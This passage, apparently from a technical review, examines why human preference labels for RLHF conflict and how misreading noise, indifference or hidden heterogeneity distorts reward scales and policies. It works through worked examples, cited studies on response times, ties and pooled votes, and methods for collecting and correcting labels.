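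The method usually worked, but it failed when most answers were random, regardless of the number of groups. If 90% of answers are coin tosses, a response that a group would otherwise choose 99% of the time gets chosen only 54.9% of the time, so every group looks almost indifferent. The method also failed when there were many groups with similar rewards. With five groups, it underestimated the share of random answers.

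Even when the method recovers groups accurately, they may not represent different values. Chawla and colleagues also asked language models which of two US cities had the larger population. For one model, the method found several rankings. Two of them placed Denver third among 50 cities, while the most common placed it 41st. The question has a correct answer, so these groups reflect different mistakes.

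Chawla and colleagues also analysed human choices about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. They found a pattern of protecting vulnerable people in 59% of comparisons and a pattern of protecting high-status people in 26%. But their model assigns a group to each comparison, not to each person, so the second pattern could come from 26% of people or from everyone 26% of the time. They also warn that their method can't distinguish separate groups from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

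### What response times add

The response-time test for cyclic preferences assumed that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses the same assumption to prove that response times can show which option a person prefers on average, whatever the distribution of the noise in their choices.

If A has at least as many votes as B by every cutoff time, the theorem implies that people prefer A on average. A fast choice means a large difference in value, so this condition ensures that large differences favour A at least as often as B.

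Suppose 70 choices go to A after five seconds and 30 go to B after 12. A leads 70 to 0 at first and 70 to 30 by the end, so the average preference favours A. If the times are swapped, B leads 30 to 0 at first, but A leads 70 to 30 by the end. The test is then inconclusive, because a few strong preferences for B might outweigh many weak preferences for A. When the choices come from different people, the argument also requires speed to relate to strength of preference in the same way for everyone.

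#### A model of choice and time

The drift-diffusion model gives a more precise link by treating a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the higher-reward response at a rate equal to the reward difference. The person chooses A when the total reaches +½ or B when it reaches −½. The resulting choice probabilities exactly match those of the Bradley-Terry model.

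The average final total equals the drift rate multiplied by the average decision time. Since the average final total is half of A's lead, for people with the same rewards:

reward difference = ½ × [P(A) − P(B)] / average decision time

The model also predicts different response times for the three stories. Suppose people with no preference take an average of 20 seconds to decide, and those with a firm preference have a reward difference of 10:

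| Population with a 70–30 vote | Average time for A votes | Average time for B votes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: everyone slightly prefers A | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Indifference: 40% firmly prefer A, 60% have no preference | 11 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Hidden heterogeneity: 70% firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |

In principle, anonymous labels with response times could distinguish the causes without repeats or a tie option. But developers can't simply apply the formula for the reward difference to a mixed group. People with weak preferences take longer, so they would get too much weight in the average.

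#### Response times in reward models

Several recent papers use response times to train reward models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines them with choices, using a loss function designed so that small errors in predicting response times don't bias the rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats response times as a signal of how strong a preference is, and argues that learning this strength helps reward models generalise.

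*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to people with different preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers models that adapt to a new type of person from a few examples, without further training. It proves that choices alone aren't enough to adapt correctly to every possible type, but that adding response times removes this obstacle. The proof assumes that choices follow the drift-diffusion model and that several annotators share each type's rewards, so it doesn't cover pooled labels from annotators of unknown type.

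Long responses make the method harder to use because the recorded time includes reading. De Langis and colleagues found that labelers who agreed with each other took an average of 315 milliseconds per word. At that speed, reading two 300-word responses takes more than three minutes, and the 15-second difference between the noise and hidden heterogeneity explanations is only about 8% of that. Labelers who disagreed read about 7% more slowly than those who agreed, so a difference in reading speed could hide almost all of the 15 seconds.

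## What happens to reward scales when the cause is misread?

Developers who can't tell why labels conflict still have to train on them, and every method of turning votes into rewards assumes some cause for the conflict. Choice modelling, which infers what people value from what they pick, faced this problem long before RLHF. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that such models measure value in a unit that depends on how noisy the choices are. If two groups have identical tastes but one answers more erratically, the model will estimate weaker preferences for that group.

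### Noise sets the unit of reward

Suppose the true reward difference between A and B is D, and s is the size of the noise in people's answers. The probability of choosing A is logistic(D/s), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives D/s, not D. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every reward difference. If labelers were right about a pair 90% of the time, they would now be right 75% of the time, because halving the log-odds lowers the odds from 9 to 3.

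This does no harm if everyone has the same rewards and the noise is the same everywhere. The ideal policy depends on the fitted difference divided by beta, which is D / (s × beta), so halving beta cancels a doubling of the noise. The same is true of direct preference optimization. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the labels determine only the ratio of the penalty coefficient to the noise. A developer who tries several values of beta and keeps the best model therefore corrects for the noise without measuring it.

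A single beta can't correct for noise that varies between prompts. If people judge poems with twice as much noise as recipes, halving beta restores the right policy for poems but optimizes the policy for recipes twice as strongly as intended.

The reward scale also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that different assumptions about noise lead to different training objectives. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% vote implies a reward difference 5.4 times as large as a 70% vote does. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the ratio is 4.4.

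#### Stronger preferences or steadier answers?

Noise can also vary between people. Suppose Ann's choices fit a reward of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, while Ben's fit 1 and 0.5. Ben may care half as much about both qualities, or he may care as much as Ann but answer with twice the noise. His choices would look the same in either case. Repeating the questions wouldn't show which is true, because it would only estimate the same choice probabilities more precisely.

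In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), Fiebig, Keane and colleagues responded to an argument that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in noise, which scales all of a person's preferences up or down together. They tried to separate the two by comparing models with and without variation in noise on ten datasets.

Hess and Rose replied in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that scale and tastes can't be separated, because choices reveal only the product of the two. A model with a separate scale term may fit better simply because it allows more varied patterns of preference. Hess and Train (2017) added in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that preferences can rise and fall together for other reasons. For example, anglers who care more than average about a site's fish stock also tend to care more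 about its scenery. Sorting people into types doesn't solve the problem either, since two types may differ in taste, noise or both.

Developers can make progress by linking noise to something they can measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the noise in a labeler's choices depend on the labeler's characteristics and estimates this relationship together with the rewards. But a characteristic such as expertise could affect both what people want and how reliably they answer. Hess and Rose warn that what models of this kind estimate as differences in noise can still be differences in taste.

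Scores on a 0–100 scale have a similar problem. A labeler who spreads their scores widely seems to have stronger preferences than one who keeps them close together.

### Slips that look like weak preferences

Unlike the noise in the Bradley-Terry model, slips may be just as common on easy pairs as on hard ones. Suppose a labeler's intended choice follows the Bradley-Terry model with a true difference d, but the recorded label is wrong with probability e. The labeler can produce a vote for A by choosing A without a slip or choosing B with one:

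p = (1 − e) × logistic(d) + e × [1 − logistic(d)] = e + (1 − 2e) × logistic(d)

The Bradley-Terry model then fits a difference of ln[p / (1 − p)]. However large d becomes, p can't exceed 1 − e, so the fitted difference for the pair can't exceed

ln[(1 − e) / e]

With a slip rate of 10%, this ceiling is ln 9, or about 2.20. A true difference of 0.5 gives a fitted difference of 0.40, which is a fifth too small. A true difference of 3 gives 1.83, which is almost two fifths too small, so clear improvements look more like marginal ones.

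A developer who knows the slip rate can reverse the calculation:

d = ln[(p − e) / (1 − e − p)]

The corrected difference depends heavily on the slip rate e. For a 70% vote, it is 0.85 with no slips, 1.10 at a slip rate of 10%, 1.61 at 20% and 2.20 at 25%. At 30%, as in the first of the three stories, the vote is exactly at the ceiling and no finite difference fits, so we can infer from the votes that everyone prefers A, but not by how much.

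The reward model of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers match the person's preference by luck, so the slip rate is 5%, which limits the log-odds of choosing the preferred option to 2.94. If labelers slip less often than this, the correction makes reward differences too large.

Slips can also distort rewards when a model fits several pairs together. Suppose A's true reward is 3 above B's, and B's is 3 above C's. With 10% slips, A beats B 86% of the time, B beats C 86% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting gaps are 1.46 between neighbours and 2.92 between A and C, about half their true values. These gaps predict 81% for each neighbouring pair, compared with 86% in the labels, and 95% for A against C, compared with 90%.

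A single beta can't correct for teams with different slip rates. If the true reward difference is 2 on each of two prompts, a careful team with a 5% slip rate produces a fitted difference of 1.68 on one, while a hurried team with a 25% slip rate produces 0.80 on the other. To recover the true difference, the developer would need to multiply the first by 1.2 and the second by 2.5.

### Ties that look like votes

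Forced choice also shrinks reward differences when labelers would rather report a tie. The size of the effect depends on the tie parameter θ in the Rao-Kupper model, which allows more ties as θ increases. If labelers who see a tie pick each response half the time, the odds of a vote for A are:

[P(A) + ½ P(tie)] / [P(B) + ½ P(tie)]

Putting in the Rao-Kupper probabilities and writing x for exp(d) gives:

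odds = x × (1 + θ² + 2θx) / [2θ + (1 + θ²)x]

Taking logarithms gives the formula that Liu, Ge and Zhu derived:

fitted difference = d + ln{(1 + θ² + 2θx) / [2θ + (1 + θ²)x]}

When d is positive, the second term is negative, so the fitted difference is too small. The error grows with d but never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²) / 2θ]. With θ = 3, this limit is 0.51.

The table compares these ties with 10% slips:

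| True difference | Fitted with 10% slips | Fitted with ties, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 4.50 |

The two distortions are almost equal for small differences. For large differences, slips cause much more distortion, because labelers rarely report ties on clear-cut pairs.

Forced ties shrink small reward differences by a proportion equal to the square of the tie rate on equally good responses. If θ is 3, half of the answers on such pairs are ties, so small differences shrink by a quarter. If θ is 1.44, the lowest value consistent with the tie rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they shrink by only about 3%. If labelers split forced ties evenly, these ties are unlikely to distort rewards much unless the true θ is much higher than 1.44.

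The distortion is larger if some people choose at random on every pair, no matter how different the responses are. In the second story, 60 of 100 labelers toss a coin, so the slip formula applies with e set to 30%, which gives a ceiling of 0.85.

#### Experiments with artificial ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu tested their ideas on a public dataset of more than 160,000 human choices between chatbot responses. The dataset had no ties, so they used two AI models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to pick out pairs of equally good responses. One model picked out 847 pairs, about 0.5% of the data, and the other picked out 3,553, about 2%.

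They then trained a small language model with the tie formula and compared it with one trained on forced choices alone. When tied pairs made up a large enough share of the training data, the AI judges usually preferred responses from the model trained with ties. The researchers acknowledge the lack of human tie labels as a limitation. They also set θ to 5, which implies that two thirds of answers on equally good pairs would be ties, and this is hard to reconcile with the low tie rates they found.

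They also tried to correct the rewards without any tie labels. With θ = 5, the accuracy of a very small model rose from 53% to 60%. But the correction, as they describe it, should make the shrinkage worse. Suppose the true difference is 1 and θ is 3. Ordinary training gives 0.77. The correction converts this 0.77 into 1 before the model's prediction is compared with the votes. A difference of 1 predicts more votes for A than people actually cast, so training lowers the model's output to 0.58. The gain in accuracy therefore probably has another cause.

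### Opposed preferences that look like noise

Accidental labeling mistakes and evenly split ties shrink the reward difference between two responses but leave the right one ahead. But when people want different things, pooling their votes can give the wrong response a higher reward.

Suppose 70% of people favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 5. The average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so B has the higher average reward. A's expected share of the votes is:

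0.7 × logistic(1) + 0.3 × logistic(−5) = 51.2% + 0.2% = 51.4%

The fitted difference is ln(51.4/48.6), or about 0.055 in favour of A.

The pooled result is wrong because a firm preference produces nearly the same votes however strong it is. If the minority favoured B by 10 instead of 5, the average would fall from −0.8 to −2.3, but the fitted difference would fall only from 0.055 to 0.047.

If beta is 0.1 and the original model produces both responses equally often, the pooled rewards lead to a policy that gives A 63% of the time. The average reward would lead to a policy that favours B by about 3,000 to 1.

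A developer would need to know that the minority really cares five times as much before concluding that B is the better choice. The minority may care no more than the majority but answer with a fifth of the noise. If each group favours its preferred response by the same amount, A has the higher average reward. Comparing average rewards is therefore reliable only if everyone's rewards use the same unit.

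Noise can also change which response wins the vote. If everyone answered with twice as much noise, A's share would fall from 51.4% to 45.8%, and the pooled rewards would favour B. This happens because more noise makes preference differences smaller relative to the noise, and the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences. Someone who cares five times as much then has nearly five times the effect on the vote, so the vote follows the average preference more closely. Changing beta can't undo the reversal, because beta affects the size of a reward difference but not its sign. In a three-response example from Shirali and colleagues, doubling the noise also reverses the order of two responses.

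#### Pooled rewards and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, when there are more than two responses, pooled rewards put the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by its average share of votes against all the others.

At its best fit, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same number of wins for each response as the response actually had. If every pair has the same number of labels, a response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

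Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each labeler always follows their ranking:

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to both of the others, but B has the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had collected votes only on A and B, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. At a beta of 0.1, the policy would then favour A over B by 58 to 1, whereas adding the votes on C makes it favour B by 21 to 1.

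This result isn't obviously bad. B is the first or second choice of every labeler, while A is the last choice of 40%. But the developer may not realise that the choice between A and B depends on which other responses people saw. Labelers could also exploit the rule. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first.

The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any reward. Projects that compare every pair in a set of responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, come closer to these conditions than projects that collect only two responses per prompt. With two responses per prompt, other responses can affect a pair's rewards only through patterns that the reward model learns across prompts.

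Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooled rewards rank responses in the same order as their average rewards if the hidden influences on people's choices act as independent random noise with the same distribution for each response. This condition fails when one response divides people more than another. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of these users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the pooled rewards favour leaving this information out, even if a minority needs it badly.

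#### A reward model with two aims

In an experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset that combines two kinds of labels. For half of the pairs, labelers chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the combined data. They then tested how often each model gave a higher reward to a harmful answer than to a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

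| Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lies between the other two, as we would expect if it averages two conflicting aims. The researchers knew which instructions each labeler had followed, but in an ordinary dataset, labelers with different ideas of a good response could produce the same conflict without anyone noticing.

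#### How often does pooling change the order?

Shirali and colleagues extended the Borda result to direct preference optimization and to datasets in which some responses appear more often than others. Each response then ranks by its average share of votes against the responses that labelers happened to see. In one of their examples, two equally large groups have these rewards:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
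|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If the third response makes up 2% of the data, the method correctly ranks the second response highest, but if the third response's share rises to 4%, it ranks the first response highest.

The researchers looked for such reversals in real opinions by analysing 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents and calculated how the Borda ranking would change if some options appeared more often in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136 (9%), so reversals don't require contrived preferences. But the respondents chose from lists of answers rather than comparing chatbot responses, and the researchers had to assume a formula to turn those answers into rewards.

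They also relabeled chatbot responses according to three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Although these types were designed to disagree, a single reward model trained on their pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Direct preference optimization agreed on only 67.4%, although differences in training may explain part of this gap.

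### Majority votes that look like certainty

Some developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label. A 70–30 split in favor of A then becomes one label for A and none for B, which is equivalent to a 100–0 split in a Bradley-Terry model. The best-fitting reward difference is ln(100/0), which is infinite, so training can always improve the fit by making the difference larger. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the training objective may therefore have no minimum, and add a penalty for large rewards. The size of the difference then depends on the penalty, or on when the developer stops training, instead of on how people voted.

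A neural network learns from many similar pairs, and small panels sometimes reach different verdicts, which keeps the rewards finite. Suppose each labeler has a 70% chance of choosing the better response in every pair. The following differences fit the majority labels:

| Labelers per pair | Majority for the better response | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 1.29 |
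| 5 | 83.7% | 1.64 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The fitted difference more than triples, although neither the responses nor the labelers have changed.

Keeping only pairs on which everyone agrees inflates rewards even faster. Three labelers all choose the better response 34.3% of the time and all choose the worse one 2.7% of the time. Among the remaining pairs, the odds in favor of the better response are 12.7 to 1, so the fitted reward difference is 2.54. This is exactly three times the original 0.85, because requiring all three labelers to agree multiplies their odds together. With five labelers per pair, the difference would be five times the original.

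If every pair has the same number of labelers, a larger beta can cancel out this inflation. If some pairs have three labelers and others have five, it can't, and the pairs with five will seem to have larger differences in quality.

When people want different things, majority labels also omit the size of the majority. A pair that splits people 51–49 gets the same label as one that splits them 99–1, so the reward model can't learn that people disagree much more about the first pair.

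### Close votes that look like ties

The opposite mistake is to read a close vote as indifference. A 50–50 vote gives a fitted reward difference of zero whether everyone is indifferent or two groups disagree, so the policy keeps the original model's odds between A and B. This is harmless if nobody has a preference, but if the groups firmly disagree, the policy favors the group whose preferred response the original model was already more likely to produce.

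When the cause is noise, treating the disagreement as indifference can hide small but real improvements. Suppose everyone prefers A, but people choose B by mistake 45% of the time because the pair is hard to judge. A developer who rounds the resulting 55–45 vote to a tie discards a preference that everyone shares.

### Slips that look like groups

Looking for types of labelers in noisy data can create groups that don't exist. Suppose every labeler compares a brief and a detailed response to each of five prompts. They all prefer brief responses but choose the detailed one by mistake 30% of the time. A developer looks for two types by assigning each labeler entirely to the more likely type, starting with the guess that one type chooses brief responses 60% of the time and the other 40%.

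The algorithm puts everyone who chose at least three brief responses in the first type and everyone else in the second:

| | Share of labelers | Votes for brief responses | Fitted difference, brief minus detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 84% | 77% | 1.19 |
| Second type | 16% | 36% | −0.58 |

Further rounds don't change the groups, and adding more labelers doesn't remove them. With beta at 0.1, a model personalised for the second group would favour detailed responses by more than 300 to 1, even though everyone in that group prefers brief ones. A different starting guess can produce different groups, one choosing brief responses 86% of the time and the other 52%.

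Collecting more votes from each labeler reduces the problem. With 50 votes each, the algorithm would produce two groups that choose brief responses about 75% and 65% of the time, so both would at least get the right response. The full algorithm, which splits each labeler's votes between types, could in principle estimate the two types as identical if it had unlimited labelers, but its estimates from a small sample can still show a difference that doesn't exist.

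People without a preference can also create false groups, as in the second story. This mistake does less harm, because the misclassified people are happy with either response.

### Nine combinations of cause and reading

The table summarises the likely effects of each reading. "Order" is the ranking of several responses, "size" is how far apart their rewards are, and "sign" is which response in a pair has the higher reward.

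| True cause | Read as noise: one reward for everyone | Read as indifference: close votes become ties | Read as hidden heterogeneity: one reward per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | **Order:** usually right. **Size:** too small with constant slips, too large after majority voting. **Sign:** right with enough labels. | **Order:** loses fine distinctions. **Size:** small differences become zero. **Sign:** lost on close pairs. | **Order:** varies between invented types. **Size:** too large for some types, too small for others. **Sign:** can be wrong for an invented minority. |
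| **Indifference** | **Order:** right if people split ties evenly. **Size:** too small, or too large after majority voting. **Sign:** can be wrong if people share a habit, such as picking longer responses. | **Order:** right. **Size:** right if the tie model fits. **Sign:** right. | **Order:** varies between invented types. **Size:** reflects preferences that some people don't have. **Sign:** wrong for some types, at little cost. |
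| **Hidden heterogeneity** | **Order:** follows the Borda count. **Size:** understates strong preferences. **Sign:** wrong for the minority and sometimes for the average. | **Order:** hides disputes. **Size:** near zero even if people care. **Sign:** missing for both groups. | **Order:** right for each type if the data identify the types. **Size:** hard to compare between types. **Sign:** right for each type. |

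### From a 70–30 vote to a policy

The effect of a misread reward also depends on what the original model tends to write. The next table shows the ideal policy under several treatments of the 70–30 vote, with beta at 0.1. It covers one case where the original model produces A and B equally often, and another where it is a million times more likely to produce B than A, which can happen when A is a long and unusual response.

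| Treatment of the votes | Reward difference | Policy if A and B start equal | Policy if B starts a million times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the raw votes | 0.85 | A by 4,800 to 1 | B by 210 to 1 |
| Correct for assumed 20% slips | 1.61 | A by 9.8 million to 1 | A by 10 to 1 |
| Use majorities of five | 1.64 | A by 13 million to 1 | A by 13 to 1 |
| Keep unanimous panels of three | 2.54 | A by 110 billion to 1 | A by 110,000 to 1 |
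| Treat the pair as a tie | 0 | Even | B by a million to 1 |

If A and B start out equally likely, the first four treatments lead to almost the same behaviour, because the policy produces A at least 99.97% of the time. If B starts out much more likely, the size of the reward difference determines which response people get.

With the raw votes in the second case, the policy almost always gives people B. If the cause is noise, this disappoints everyone, because everyone prefers A. If the cause is indifference, it disappoints the 40% who prefer A and makes no difference to the rest. If the cause is hidden heterogeneity, it satisfies the 30% who prefer B but not the 70% who prefer A. The corrections in the next three rows reverse these outcomes, so they help everyone if the cause is noise but harm the minority if it is hidden heterogeneity.

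A separate reward for each group could satisfy both, but the developer would also need to know which group each user belongs to. Labels from past users can't provide this for a new user whose preferences the developer hasn't observed.

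## How should RLHF projects collect and use inconsistent labels?

A project that records only which response won can't find out later why its labelers disagreed. Five additions to the data would help, and a project could collect most of them for a sample of its labels.

| What to collect | What it helps to tell apart | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler IDs | Scattered mistakes from one person's steady habits | Privacy safeguards, and many labels per person | A habit may be a bias, such as favouring the left side |
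| Repeats of some pairs | Lasting differences between people from one person's reversals | One extra label per repeat | People copy remembered answers or change their minds |
| "Equally good" and "can't say" buttons | Indifference and indecision from real preferences | Fewer votes for either response | People use the buttons to skip work |
| Strength of preference | Slight preferences from strong ones | A slightly longer task | People use the scale differently |
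| Rankings of three or more responses | Groups with different rankings from random choice | More reading per task | One misread response spoils several pairs |

Storing labeler IDs takes almost no effort, but it helps only if each person labels enough pairs. The median PRISM labeler completed six conversations. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes filtering users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, to find those suitable for testing personalised rewards. The filters, which also selected for quality and difficulty, kept 131 of 13,383 users.

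Labelers also need to see some of the same prompts. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether Ann likes long answers or just saw long answers that happened to be better. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) couldn't be applied to PRISM in its original form because PRISM lacked this overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset with more labels per person and more shared prompts. Its median labeler completed 26 conversations, and at least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset also uses deliberately varied responses, because choices between near-identical ones reveal little about people's tastes.

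In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), participants rated two responses on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or reported a tie. The ratings of written responses differed by an average of 3.3 points when people reported a tie and 41.7 when they chose a winner. People therefore used the tie button much as intended, although setting the sliders first may have encouraged them to answer consistently.

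Each written comparison took 79 seconds on average, which costs about 26 cents at the study's pay of $12 an hour. One person's ratings were unreliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.24, where 1 would mean that ratings varied only because the responses did. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised the correlation to 0.74 and cost about $2.40 per pair. But an average doesn't show why people disagreed, so a project should keep the individual ratings too.

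Rankings save reading time. An annotator who ranks four responses produces six pairwise labels after reading four texts, while six separate comparisons would require reading twelve. But an annotator who misreads one response may get three of the six labels wrong.

### How many repeats are enough?

Repeats can replace some expert checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a labeler judges a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful answers change with probability δ/2, then

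P(same answer twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

When δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats 95% of their answers, and someone who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%.

An expert may disagree with a label because the labeler wants something different. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, on three of four datasets, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per person to judge reliably who is careful. Asking people the same question twice did better over a wide range of sample sizes, but these results were calculated from estimated preferences and assumed values of δ, not measured on people who answered twice.

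The formula also treats every arbitrary answer as careless, so a careful labeler with no preference gets a low score. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading gets a perfect score. Bonuses for self-agreement, which the paper analyses, could encourage such shortcuts.

Suppose a project expects its labelers to repeat about 70% of their answers and wants to estimate this rate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. If all repeats are independent, it needs

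1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 repeated pairs

Some labelers are steadier than others, so several repeats from one person tell us less than the same number from different people. With m repeats per labeler, the required total grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variance in agreement that comes from differences between labelers. If individual agreement rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.1² / (0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.048. At 26 cents per label, the repeats would cost:

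| Repeats per labeler | Labelers needed | Total repeats | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 323 | $85 |
| 5 | 77 | 385 | $101 |
| 20 | 31 | 620 | $163 |
| 100 | 19 | 1,900 | $500 |

With fewer than 16 labelers, no number of repeats would be enough. Ten people, as in the repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would leave an uncertainty of at least 6 points. The labelers studied by Abercrombie and colleagues differed less from one another, with a standard deviation of about 3 points after we allow for chance. With that smaller spread, a project with 20 repeats per labeler would need only about 350 repeats in total.

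The project should choose the repeated pairs at random. Developers sometimes look for the comparisons that are most informative for training a reward model. This favours uncertain pairs because, as Liu, Shi and Sun show, near-certain outcomes add little information. A sample chosen this way will have a higher rate of reversals than the full dataset.

These numbers are for one overall rate. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat labels on a small subset alongside ordinary labels. Diagnosing each pair separately takes far more data, so a practical compromise is to compare broad kinds of prompts, such as coding questions and personal advice, with a few hundred repeats for each.

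### When do more labels help?

If noise causes the inconsistency, the simplest remedy is to collect more labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much this helps. A large reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons in place of human labelers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of many responses, and scored the picks with the large model.

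The best score each small model achieved rose roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. The highest of n random draws from a bell curve also rises roughly as √(log n).

The researchers then added Bradley-Terry noise, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The trend persisted, and the formula explained about 95% of the variation in scores, compared with about 99% without noise. The scores could still have been lower at every size, so the similar trend doesn't mean that the noise was harmless.

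The case for collecting more labels is strongest when label flips are independent and become rarer as the reward difference grows, so that the better response always has more than an even chance of winning. Aouad and colleagues prove that if each response is compared with many others, its share of wins becomes a reliable guide to its true reward, even with only one label per pair.

When annotators are indifferent between two responses, collecting more labels won't identify a better one. If they choose at random, more labels bring the vote closer to 50–50. If they all default to the longer response, more labels strengthen the reward model's bias toward length.

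With hidden heterogeneity, there is no single set of true rewards to recover. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer response A, with a reward 0.5 higher than B's, while the other 10% find A offensive and give B a reward 10.5 higher. A gets 56% of the votes, although its average reward is 0.6 lower than B's. With 300,000 labels instead of 600, a developer would know the 56% more precisely but would still favour A.

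### Training methods that assume noise

Label smoothing treats each label as having a small chance ε of being wrong, so a vote for A counts as 1 − ε votes for A and ε votes for B. This keeps a single label from making the model too confident.

A noise-corrected loss tries to undo the errors instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for direct preference optimization (DPO):

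corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss if A won − ε × loss if B won] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 10%, a vote for A counts as 1.125 votes for A and −0.125 votes for B. Both methods assume noise, but they move the reward difference in opposite directions:

| Share of votes for A | Standard | Label smoothing, ε = 10% | Noise-corrected, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
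| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | No finite value |

The correction becomes unstable as ε approaches one half. When ε is 40%, each vote for A counts as three votes for A and minus two for B, so a few unusual labels can have a large effect.

Developers also have to choose ε. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong. But disagreement alone can't establish such an error rate, because the labelers may want different things.

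If the data include labeler IDs, a model can estimate each person's reliability along with the rewards. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews models of this kind, including one that also accounts for irrelevant features such as a response's position on the screen. In another, each labeler follows either the shared rewards or their exact opposite. This helps if someone has misread the instructions and picks the worse response every time. But if that person sincerely wants something else, the model will count their votes for one response as evidence for the other.

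#### Correcting labels during training

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) combines the noise and indifference readings. It measures how strongly the model being trained already favours the chosen response, compared with other pairs. Strong agreement with the label suggests that the label is correct, strong disagreement suggests that it is reversed, and anything in between suggests a tie. The method then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages the model from strongly favouring either response, in proportion to the estimated likelihood of each case.

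Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, responses from models trained this way beat those from ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In a harder test, the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels and compared each method with DPO trained on the original labels. The new method still won 61.9% of comparisons and the next-best method won 56.9%, while four others fell to between 27% and 39%. That test used only 80 prompts, so the gap between the top two could be due to chance.

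These results provide little evidence about human inconsistency because the main training dataset, UltraFeedback, has AI-generated labels, the label flips were simulated, and an AI reward model picked the winners. On one benchmark, the new method's win rate was 76.9% with that reward model as judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Cho and colleagues also tested their method on human votes from MultiPref. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 for pairs on which everyone agreed and 0.100 for pairs that most people had called a tie. The difference is in the right direction but too small to help much in identifying real ties.

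The method also favours the model's current prediction over the label. If the model has learned the majority's preferences, the method may treat sincere minority votes as flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests less random simulated flips, which depend on response length and create a bias towards shorter responses.

### Training methods that use ties

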